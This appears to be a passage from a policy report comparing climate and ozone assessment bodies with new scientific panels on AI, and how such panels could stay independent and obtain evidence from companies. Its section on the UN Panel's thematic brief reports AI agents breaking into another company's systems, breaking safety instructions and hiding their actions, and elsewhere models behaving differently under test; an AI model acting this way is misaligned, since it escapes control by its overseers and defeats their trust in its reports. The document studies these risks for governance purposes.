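UNEP can still write about a single government's decisions because no government can veto the text. According to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*, the 2025 report discussed the effects of the American decision to leave the Paris Agreement and of American policies that increase fossil fuel emissions. In an IPCC approval session, one determined delegation could have held up such a passage.

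Changes of method can also make the headline number misleading. In 2026 UNEP put the 2035 emissions gap for the 1.5°C goal at 16 billion tonnes, but under the previous year's definition it would have been 25 billion. The old benchmark assumed that deep cuts had begun in 2020 and that the world would barely exceed 1.5°C. Because that is no longer possible, UNEP now measures the gap against a path that passes 1.7°C before coming back down. So the gap looks smaller partly because governments missed the earlier target. Warming projections need similar caution. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put warming under full pledges at 2.3 to 2.5°C, slightly lower than the 2026 figure, but changes in method accounted for a third of the improvement reported in 2025.

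### How the ozone assessments worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC consumption by 1998. The negotiators chose not to consider the Antarctic thinning because nobody had yet proved what caused it.

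On the day of the signing, a NASA research aircraft flew into the hole from southern Chile and recorded ozone falling sharply where chlorine monoxide, a by-product of CFC breakdown, rose. Six months later, in March 1988, a NASA-led panel of more than 100 scientists concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the hole and that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere.

The reaction of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, is the best evidence of influence. On 4 March 1988 its chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The panel published its findings on 15 March, and nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The company also hoped to sell substitutes, but it had that hope before 15 March, so that motive alone does not explain why it changed its position after the findings came out.

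The protocol has two features that turned later findings into law more quickly. Article 6 requires parties to review the controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, using reports from expert panels. Parties can then tighten limits on chemicals already covered through an "adjustment", which binds every party six months after formal notice. If they cannot reach consensus, a qualified majority can decide. They have always reached consensus, though a government that tries to block a decision knows it could be outvoted. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

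| Meeting | What scientists had found | What governments agreed for CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | CFCs could thin the ozone layer | Halve consumption by 1998 |
| London, 1990 | CFCs had caused the hole, and halving use would not stop chlorine from building up | End consumption by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Ozone was also thinning over populated regions in spring and summer | End consumption by 1996 |

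Halving CFC use would not have stopped CFCs from building up in the atmosphere, because some last for about a century and emissions would still have outpaced their breakdown. Holding CFC levels steady would have taken a cut of around 85 per cent, and lowering them would have taken a larger one. In 1989 the protocol's scientific panel reported that chlorine levels would at least double over the following century even if every country complied with the 1987 limits.

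The London meeting shows the value of adjustments. The faster schedule for CFCs, an adjustment, took effect in March 1991. The meeting added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by amendment, and those controls did not take effect until August 1992, at first only for countries that had ratified the amendment.

However, the move to a total ban began before the protocol's own panels had finished their first reports. The European Community and the United States both announced in March 1989 that they wanted to end CFC use by 2000. The NASA-led findings of 1988 had already persuaded them. Nine months before the 1992 Copenhagen meeting, President George H. W. Bush also moved the American deadline up to the end of 1995. The protocol helped most by turning the leading countries' decisions into binding rules for the others.

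### The technology panel

The technology panel, which the parties merged with an economics panel in 1990, had to work out which uses of CFCs people could give up and how soon. Its committees covered refrigeration, foams, solvents and other uses, and many of their members were engineers from companies that made or used the chemicals. In 1989 the panel concluded that the world could cut CFC use by at least 95 per cent by 2000.

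As a result, a government that wanted more time had to name a use that had no substitute. Electronics firms, for example, had said that they needed CFCs to clean circuit boards, but their engineers soon found that they could clean many boards with water-based products or change the soldering so that the boards did not need cleaning. The panel also reviews requests for exemptions. For years it supported continued CFC use in asthma inhalers because patients needed time to switch.

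Relying on industry engineers is risky because they may favour the products their employers sell. Competition reduced this risk, since companies that used CFCs wanted cheap alternatives from any supplier, and rival suppliers had good reason to challenge each other's claims. Without those engineers, the panel would have known much less about what was feasible.

### Was it the design or the problem?

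Conditions for acting on ozone were unusually favourable. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so governments had to deal with only a few companies. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing skin cancer deaths. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits to the United States would have been more than 60 times the cost. No comparable bargain exists for fossil fuels, which every economy uses.

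Agrawala made much the same point in 1997. Energy and land use are far more central to economic development than CFCs were. Powerful governments and most major industry groups had come to support the ozone treaty by the time it passed, while the American fossil fuel lobby still opposed a climate treaty. In his view, the positions of powerful governments and lobbies may matter more than the quality of the assessments. The early ozone assessments also succeeded with far fewer procedural rules than the IPCC and little government involvement.

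The Montreal Protocol made slower progress on methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, than on CFCs because the substitutes were poorer and the users were well organised. Both chemicals came under the same panels and adjustment procedure. Rich countries were supposed to stop using methyl bromide by 2005, with exemptions for critical uses. American strawberry and tomato growers argued that the alternatives were worse, and for 2005 the United States obtained exemptions equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. Its exemptions for most crops continued for about another decade.

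The substitutes that made the CFC ban cheap existed partly because companies expected a ban. DuPont largely stopped its research into substitutes around 1981, when regulation seemed unlikely, and restarted it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. Someone judging the ozone problem in 1981 might therefore have called it hard.

The Montreal Protocol had other strengths besides its panels. It restricts trade with countries that do not join, and since 1990 a fund has paid developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India joined soon after the fund was agreed. Comparing the ozone and climate treaties can't separate the effects of trade rules, money and expert advice, or show that an IPCC with ozone-style panels would have cut emissions faster. It does show that a regular assessment is more useful when governments can act on it quickly, as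 they did in London in 1990. Under the Paris Agreement, governments can only ask each other to pledge more.

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs, are the closest thing to a test. They do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Kyoto covered them from 1997, but global emissions kept rising. At a 2016 meeting in Kigali, governments added them to the Montreal Protocol, with a schedule to cut their use by more than 80 per cent by the late 2040s. Companies had better substitutes by 2016, so the treaty was not the only thing that had changed. Emissions of fluorinated gases, which include HFCs, still rose in 2025, but most developing countries only had to freeze their HFC consumption in 2024 and do not have to start cutting it until 2029.

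## What have the first scientific panels on AI done so far?

Two bodies now assess AI for governments, and both work much faster than the IPCC. The International AI Safety Report has come out twice since January 2025, and the UN's panel of 40 experts published its first report within four months of its first meeting. Ministers and diplomats have paid attention to both. No government decision has yet clearly depended on either body's work, though a Californian law comes fairly close.

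### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first summit on AI safety and backed a report on what scientists know about the most capable AI systems. The British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, to chair the report. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks, and reviews what these systems can do, what harm they might cause, and how well the known safeguards work.

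More than 100 experts contribute. Governments take part through an advisory panel, with members nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say on the text. Governments therefore have much less control than they do in the IPCC.

Bengio's team has timed its main publications for the AI summits that followed Bletchley. An interim report came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit, and full reports followed in January 2025 and February 2026, before the summits in Paris and Delhi. The team also published shorter updates in late 2025, because the technology was changing too fast for a yearly report.

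The arrangement depends heavily on Britain, which pays for the work and runs the secretariat from its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. No treaty or UN vote protects the report, so a British government that lost interest could end it. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, backed the first full report but declined to back the second. Because no government approves the text, the American decision could not delay publication, whereas a similar refusal could delay an IPCC report. But American officials are not committed to the findings.

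### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN's panel began with an advisory group that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up in October 2023. The group recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and governments promised both in September 2024. The UN General Assembly settled the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

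Under the resolution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and does no experiments. It must publish one report a year, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a standard close to the IPCC's. It may also publish thematic briefs when it sees a need. Military AI is outside its mandate.

The Secretary-General held an open call and recommended 40 people for three-year terms, with no more than two from any country or employer. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

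In February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the list of 40 proposed members. Its delegate called the Panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. America's allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped to manage a large state-owned bank.

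The vote shows that the Panel has wide political support, but not from the United States, whose government has the most influence over frontier AI. Two Americans still sit on the Panel because members serve in a personal capacity and the US government had no veto.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 |
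| Appointment | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Money | British government | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute | UN technology office, with staff from other UN agencies |
| Final say on the text | The writers | The members, by broad consensus |
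| Subject | General-purpose AI and its risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Main products | Reports in January 2025 and February 2026, with updates between | Preliminary report in July 2026, brief in September 2026, full report due in 2027 |

Governments can close the Panel, although they cannot edit its findings. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate during a review of UN digital policy in the session that opens in September 2027. The Panel's first full report is due earlier in 2027. Its members may therefore have some reason to avoid offending governments, even though their terms run until February 2029.

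### The preliminary report

The panel's members first met in March 2026 and released their preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to agree with every point. The 40 members wrote it in about three months and planned to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. An IPCC volume, by contrast, goes through three rounds of review before publication.

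The main warning is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to test it. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. A model may have seen a test's answers during training, or may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. The Panel calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence before acting, but it may arrive too late to be useful.

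The members left open the question of how AI affects jobs. They cited one study that found a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and a Danish study that found almost no effect. They offered the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects in different countries.

The report also covers subjects that a panel from rich countries might have neglected. Translation software has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a message to patients in Tigrinya, a language that seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. About 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, take no part in the main international discussions of AI governance. These findings give governments elsewhere a reason to read the report, though they may not interest officials in Washington much.

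The Panel did not fully follow its rule against prescribing policy. Its members wrote that AI developers, governments and scientists need a more sustained forum for discussion, and called a UN-based one a "promising option". They also suggested that Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI might help poorer countries. These suggestions are mild, but they make the American complaint easier to repeat because they show a UN panel favouring a larger role for the UN.

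In the United Nations (2026) press release, Ressa went further than the report, saying that the risks "to our species" were too high. The report describes catastrophic outcomes as possible but does not estimate how likely they are.

### The dialogue in Geneva

Governments discussed the report on 6 and 7 July at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting that the same resolution created. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave the Panel an hour in the main hall on the opening morning. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries and over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

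The diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia who chaired the dialogue wrote a summary that stressed gaps between rich and poor countries, computing power, skills, human rights and the protection of children. The Panel had covered all of these, but that is weak evidence that it influenced the discussion, because the developing countries had already called for fair inclusion in AI governance when the General Assembly appointed the Panel in February, and China had already asked the Panel to make building capacity a "core issue". The report may have given delegates better figures for arguments they already intended to make.

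Governments did not negotiate a text in Geneva, so the Panel had none to influence. The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, is a better opportunity because its chairs must consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, and the Panel's next annual report is due in time for it. Historians could then compare drafts from before and after the report.

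### The first thematic brief

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without a person directing the individual steps. The Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, roughly two months after the breach, which Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) dates to July. Even the IPCC's short technical papers took about six months.

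The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen if an AI system had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that let it do so. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

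The members' immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more worrying lesson was that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. People stopped this incident, but the Panel was not assured that people could control more capable agents, which might understand the safeguards and plan around them.

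The Panel gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Panel's page on the brief, says the brief offers options, not recommendations. Most of the options come from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, where organisations report incidents, outsiders examine them and engineers use several safeguards in case one fails. The Panel noted that no single company or country sees enough AI incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good argument for sharing reports internationally.

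The brief's evidence came from the two companies' disclosures, published research, and an investigation by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In July the Panel had complained that outsiders see only what developers choose to share, and in September it had to rely partly on such material. METR's investigation reduced that reliance. Still, a panel that only reviews existing work could not have produced this brief if the companies had disclosed nothing and METR had not investigated.

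The Panel checked the brief less thoroughly because it worked quickly. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders gathering at the UN that week could read it. The press release was also blunter than the findings. It said the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling", and Xinhua, China's state news agency, put that phrase in its headline.

### Traces of influence

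Both bodies clearly have access to decision-makers, the first step on the scale of evidence. In February 2026 Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute joined Bengio to discuss the Safety Report, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The UN Panel's co-chairs have briefed member states in New York. According to a United Nations transcript, the official who opened that session asked them to be candid and mentioned "how bureaucratic and slow this place sometimes can be". Bengio also attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the September brief came out.

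The next step is the uptake of ideas, where the Safety Report has done better, partly because it is older. In 2025, researchers at a conference hosted by Singapore based their list of priorities for AI safety research on it. A brief on AI deception from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board lists it as further reading. The UN Panel cites the 2026 edition for several claims, including that assurance about safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The phrase "evidence dilemma" also appeared first in the Safety Report.

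Most of this evidence is only scientists citing other scientists. The borrowed phrase is even weaker evidence, because Bengio leads both bodies and could have brought it from one to the other himself. The Panel's bibliography lists the 2026 Safety Report as two separate works, probably because of haste.

The most likely case of a scientific panel on AI changing a policy decision is in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models and asked a group of experts for advice. The group drew on the first Safety Report in its own report of June 2025. Three months later Newsom signed a law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Legislators referred to the group's principles in the law's opening findings. Climate assessments also seem to influence laws mainly through intermediate documents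 like the group's report.

But the first full Safety Report came out after California's legislators had passed the bill that Newsom vetoed, so it cannot explain why they wanted a law. At most, it helped shape a milder version that the governor would sign. The expert group also had many other sources. To show that the Safety Report made a difference, someone would have to find a provision that came from it, as New Zealand's methane target came from the IPCC.

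Bengio helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU published in July 2025. The code explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. Any ideas it shares with the Safety Report could easily have come through him, in which case the report would deserve only part of the credit.

No law found so far shows a comparable influence from the UN Panel. This means little, because the panel's preliminary report is five months old and its brief is less than three months old. Neither body can claim to have achieved the last step, reducing the danger itself.

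### Science, politics and conflicts of interest

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a panel loses scientific credibility if it is close to governments and becomes irrelevant if it is cut off from them. In the negotiations over the UN Panel, developing countries wanted governments to give it some guidance and to have more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

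Governments compromised on a vague resolution for the AI Panel. In the IPCC, an assembly of member governments decides how to prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest, but the resolution assigns those decisions to nobody. Oweke also points out that the thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. At the February vote, Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish the rules. The preliminary report does not meet that request, because its account of the process deals mainly with the number of meetings.

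Oweke's worry about irrelevance is harder to assess after only one year. An IPCC-style approval session would probably have delayed the September brief for months, and the US government might have tried to block it. The drawback of independence is that no government has accepted any sentence the Panel has written.

The Panel's independence from companies is also in doubt. By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology firms. Another member, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud, part of a Chinese group that develops leading AI models, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). In September, Ahmed reported close links between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, 2026).

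Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. They also promise, as UN experts, not to take instructions from any government or other source. These rules offer limited protection, because researchers may avoid annoying their employers without being told to. The resolution does not bar people with conflicts of interest, and it requires the UN to publish donations to the Panel but not members' disclosures. Publishing the disclosures would let outsiders judge members' conflicts for themselves.

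The Fudan review was favourable overall but noted that three rich countries and one foundation had funded the report. It described this as a realistic way to pay for such work, provided that poorer countries also gain a share in running it.

### Does the Panel let AI companies off the hook?

Two essays in the online magazine Tech Policy Press accuse the Panel of hiding human responsibility. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the preliminary report's definition of AI as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives". The Panel's definition leaves out both the objectives and the people who set them, and Salvaggio fears that governments will copy this omission into their policies. He attributes the omission partly to Bengio's concern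 with AI systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect.

The definition does leave out the makers, and a clause about them would have been easy to add. But Salvaggio's own comparison shows that the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the Panel existed, so Bengio cannot be the main cause. He also quotes a sentence from the same report that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. Elsewhere the Panel says that private firms make many of the choices about training data, safeguards and release, so a minister who read past the definition would see that people decide how AI is built and used.

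Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, make a stronger case against the September brief. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what anyone should expect of software with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak restrictions. They think the Panel presented a company's failure of security and oversight as a mystery about machines, and neglected legal liability, which would give firms a reason to be careful even if the dispute over catastrophic risk is never settled. They also criticise the Panel for warning readers that words such as "cheat" do not imply a human mind, and then describing agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the group's benefit.

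The criticism of the brief's language is fair, but the brief handles responsibility better than its critics suggest. In it, the Panel named neglected cybersecurity as the first lesson, attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices", and discussed liability, including the difficulty of proving who caused a loss and of making one firm pay for a very large one. The Panel's rule against prescribing policy also limited how hard it could press for lawsuits or new liability laws.

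The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be at fault for weak security while its training methods also produce agents that break instructions. Better security would be enough if weak security were the only problem. But if training is also a problem, a more capable agent might get past better security, and making companies pay afterwards would not by itself show them how to prevent such failures.

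### One scientist, two panels

Bengio's double role has advantages. The two bodies use similar terms, can share evidence and are less likely to repeat each other's work. He also has long experience of getting a large group to agree on a text. The UN Panel still differs from the Safety Report. Ressa has equal standing as co-chair, few of the members work mainly on catastrophic risk, and much of their report covers languages, jobs, health and children.

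Agreement between the two bodies means less than it appears to, because Bengio led both and the UN Panel relied on the Safety Report for some of its evidence. If he overestimates the danger, both reports may overstate it. A minister who reads in both that nobody can reliably control highly autonomous AI might mistake that for two separate confirmations.

Bengio is also prominent for campaigning publicly about the risk that AI could escape human control, so critics who reject that concern can easily dismiss both bodies at once, as Salvaggio's argument about the definition already suggests. The UN Panel could reduce this problem when it next elects its chairs by choosing someone who has no leading role in the Safety Report.

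## How could a body for frontier AI be independent and still know enough?

A standing body for frontier AI would probably have to exclude current company staff from membership and get its evidence through a regulator that can force companies to hand it over. Getting the evidence is harder, and only the European Union has made a serious start on it.

Climate assessors work from published research that outsiders can also read. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) note in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that 234 scientists wrote a recent IPCC assessment from about 14,000 papers. But a few companies hold much of the evidence on frontier AI. For example, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) that OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would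 get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first. Scientists outside that group can't check the claim.

Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing for stock market listings that could break records, so a researcher who holds shares could lose a lot of money if a frightening report lowered the share price. No public register shows how many AI experts are in this position. Even the paper by Ho and colleagues that proposes an independent commission has ties to the companies. Of its eleven authors, three worked for Google DeepMind and two for OpenAI, one of them as a contractor.

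### Who appoints the members?

Governments nominate experts for the IPCC, and an elected group of scientists chooses among them. Ministers are more likely to trust a body whose members they helped to find. But Ho and colleagues point out that an AI body on this model would lack a robust discipline like climate science to protect it from political interests. If a government nominated a climate scientist with eccentric views, thousands of specialists could confidently say so. AI experts still disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so a government could find a respectable expert to support almost any position.

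Appointing a panel through the UN gives it wide support, as the vote on the UN Panel showed. But the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, did not support that panel.

National academies of science could choose the members instead. Academies select people for their scientific reputation, and in 2010 an association of academies reviewed the IPCC well enough that governments adopted much of its advice. But an academy is only as independent as its country allows. Many of Pugwash's national groups worked from academies, and the Soviet state still decided which of its scientists could attend Pugwash conferences. Academies also tend to elect people late in their careers, while researchers in their twenties and thirties probably have much of the knowledge about frontier models.

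Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. Researchers from many countries and fields can take part, and no government has a veto. But the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies, and Bommasani acknowledges that industry is well represented among its leaders.

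Regulators can also appoint their own advisers. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a Scientific Panel of 60 experts in June, after an open call. Each country in the European Economic Area gets one to three places if it has suitable applicants, and four-fifths of the members must come from those countries. A regulator could fill such a panel with people who agree with it, but the Commission must publish the members' names and CVs, which makes this easier to notice.

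Splitting the choice of members between scientific organizations and governments seems safest. Academies and scientific societies could draw up a list, and governments could accept or reject it as a whole, so a government that disliked one candidate would have to reject them all. A powerful state could still oppose the body itself.

### Should experts with company ties be members?

The EU has stricter rules on company ties than the UN, which bars nobody from its panel for a conflict of interest. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members of the EU's panel may not work for a company that provides AI systems, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. They must also declare any other interest that might reasonably look like a conflict, including relevant facts about close family, and the European Commission publishes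 the declarations.

The EU rule covers jobs and contracts but not shares, so shareholders have to declare their shares but are not automatically excluded. It also has no waiting period for people who have just left a company. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI when he and Ho wrote their 2023 paper, is now a member. The EU was probably right not to exclude all former employees, because the panel would lose some of the few independent experts who have worked inside a leading company. Requiring every member to sell any shares in AI companies would be a sensible addition and would exclude far fewer people.

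The best precedent for admitting current company staff as members is the ozone treaty's technology panel, where competition between companies reduced the risk of bias. AI companies also compete fiercely, but they would all gain from lighter regulation, so they have less reason to correct one another about how dangerous their products are. A body can learn much of what company staff know by hearing them as witnesses instead. The EU's panel may hold such hearings, and the Commission must publish who took part and the conclusions.

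### Who pays, and for how long?

Every funding source in the earlier cases gave someone leverage. Governments used the IPCC's budget to argue over its timetable, Cyrus Eaton, who funded Pugwash, tried to steer its politics, and a single British government could end the International AI Safety Report by withdrawing its funding. Having several donors helps because no one donor can close the body alone, but the UN Panel's four donors could all lose interest at once.

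AI companies could easily afford to fund the body, though one that tested models would cost much more than the IPCC, which only reviews papers. Voluntary gifts would threaten its independence because a company could stop giving after a critical report. A levy fixed by law would be better. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992, and no company can withhold the fee because it dislikes a decision. Critics object that Congress has to renew the fees every five years, after the agency has negotiated terms with the industry, which gives the industry regular influence over its regulator. A levy for AI should therefore last longer than five years or renew automatically. An international body can't tax anyone, so it would need several governments to collect the levy and pass it on.

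The Commission pays members of its Scientific Panel who lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has requested. Members can also prepare a formal warning on their own initiative, but the rules provide no fee for that. This favours answering the regulator's questions over raising new ones, and a warning body should raise new questions at least as much as it answers the regulator's.

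Renewable terms raise a similar problem. The Commission decides whether to renew the two-year terms on its panel, so a member who wants to stay has some reason not to annoy it. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights serve a single nine-year term, so they don't need to please a government to be re-elected. Nine years is too long for AI, where expertise goes out of date quickly, but a single term of four or five years would give members much of the same protection.

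### Who approves the text, and what happens to dissent?

The IPCC's method of having governments approve text line by line commits them to the findings but lets any of them hold up a sentence. If a body for AI used this method, the United States and China could each hold up sentences about their own companies. Ho and colleagues suggest copying the method only if legitimacy is the body's main concern. Letting scientists decide the final text, as the UN Panel and the Safety Report do, seems the better choice while governments disagree so much.

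Scientists can also make a text too cautious on their own, as with the IPCC's 2007 projections of sea level rise. Bommasani accepts the general criticism that a body seeking agreement tends to report expected outcomes and play down extreme ones. He also notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. A consensus report on AI could therefore be weakest on the risks that governments most need to hear about.

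The obvious remedy is to publish disagreements. Members of the UN Panel did not have to agree with every point in their report, but readers can't tell who disagreed with what. Courts record disagreement better. When the International Court of Justice split over nuclear weapons in 1996, it published the votes and each judge's reasons. The US commission on the 1986 Challenger disaster printed the physicist Richard Feynman's personal findings as an appendix. He reported that estimates of the risk of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If everyone had needed to agree on the text, that comparison might well have been left out.

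If a body publishes dissents, companies and governments will quote the ones that suit them. The body can reduce this problem by stating how many members support each view, requiring dissenters to cite evidence, and printing a reply. The EU's panel needs only a simple majority to send the AI Office a formal warning, so a minority can't block one.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) offers a more quantitative way to handle disagreement. It reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the chance that an AI system leads to serious harm. Many participants thought that several teams should build separate risk models, as weather forecasters do, and compare the results. If two teams differ tenfold on the expected damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks but agree on which safeguard would reduce it most, a minister can adopt that safeguard. If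 they disagree about the safeguard too, comparing the models shows which assumption causes the dispute.

### Getting evidence out of companies

A body could rely on voluntary access, legal powers or measurement from outside. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it assess the risks and capabilities of their models, according to Decrypt's *OpenAI and Anthropic Open Up to US AI Safety Institute*. Such agreements are quick to set up, and government testers may see a model that outsiders can't. But a company that gives access voluntarily can limit or withdraw it.

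Voluntary access works best when the host wants outsiders to see something. The Soviet government let American seismologists set up near its test site in 1986, when it was not testing and wanted the world to know. An AI company likewise has a motive to let outsiders in when it is confident in its safeguards, and to keep them out when it is worried. Tests between rivals have the same limit. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's models for safety problems in the summer of 2025, but only models that were already public.

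Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the legal power to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, require access to them where necessary, and order a company to fix a problem or withdraw a model (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news site Yicai). Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Makers of the most advanced models must also take measures against specific risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*).

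The EU's Scientific Panel can make use of these powers indirectly:

1. The Commission appoints a member to lead a task.
2. If a third of the panel agrees, that member can ask the AI Office to request documents from a company. The member must show that the task is impossible without them.
3. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
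4. If the Commission obtains the documents, only the leader and up to two other members working on the task may read them, for a limited time.

No earlier body in this history could obtain company documents in this way, though the panel still depends on the regulator at every step.

The powers have limits in practice. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A regulator also has to know what to ask for. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Commission has since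 opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which should help.

Unreleased models are a harder problem. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Act exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market. It is unclear how far the EU's powers cover models still inside a laboratory, where the most capable ones are.

Members of the EU's panel must also keep what they learn confidential. Yoshua Bengio sits on that panel, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. If he reads a company's documents for the EU, he cannot use them in the Safety Report or the UN Panel's reports. An international body would need its own agreement with the Commission and a mandate that the companies' home governments accepted.

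Anyone can test a public model without permission, and METR, the non-profit whose investigation the UN Panel used in its September brief, does this professionally. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired METR and other specialists to help it notice signs that AI models are evading human oversight. Researchers can also run trials that give some novices a model and others none, then compare how far each group gets with a hacking task. Such a trial comes closer to measuring risk than an ordinary benchmark, which shows that a capability exists but not how likely anyone is to do harm with it.

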